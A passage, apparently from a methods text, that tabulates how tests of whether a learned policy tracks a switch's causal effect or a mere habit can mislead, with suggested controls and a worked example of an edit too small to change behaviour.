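| A habit passes a visible edit | Training included the same edit | Use combinations held out of training |
| A habit passes a hidden edit | It learned from rewards during the test | Count only the first choice |
| A habit passes the probe | The probe reads past rewards or the coming action | Probe before any presses, in scenes where action and effect differ |
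| A habit passes the intervention | The edit also moves the command to press | Edit the record alone, then delete it |
| A model fails a visible edit | It can't read the sign, or a habit overrides it | Test the sign in another task, and look for forecasts inside |
| A model fails the probe | It stores the effect in a form the probe can't read | Try other probes, with the same controls |
| A model fails the intervention | The edit misses part of the estimate, or other parts compensate | Edit several places together |

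A model can also appear to fail because the experimenter's edit was too small. If wear reduces the switch's effect from 0.5 to 0.2, pressing for a delivery worth 1 is still worth 0.2, which is more than the penalty, so a model that accounts for the wear correctly keeps pressing. To make pressing no longer worthwhile, the experimenter has to reduce the effect below 0.1, or keep it at 0.2 and offer a delivery worth less than 0.5.
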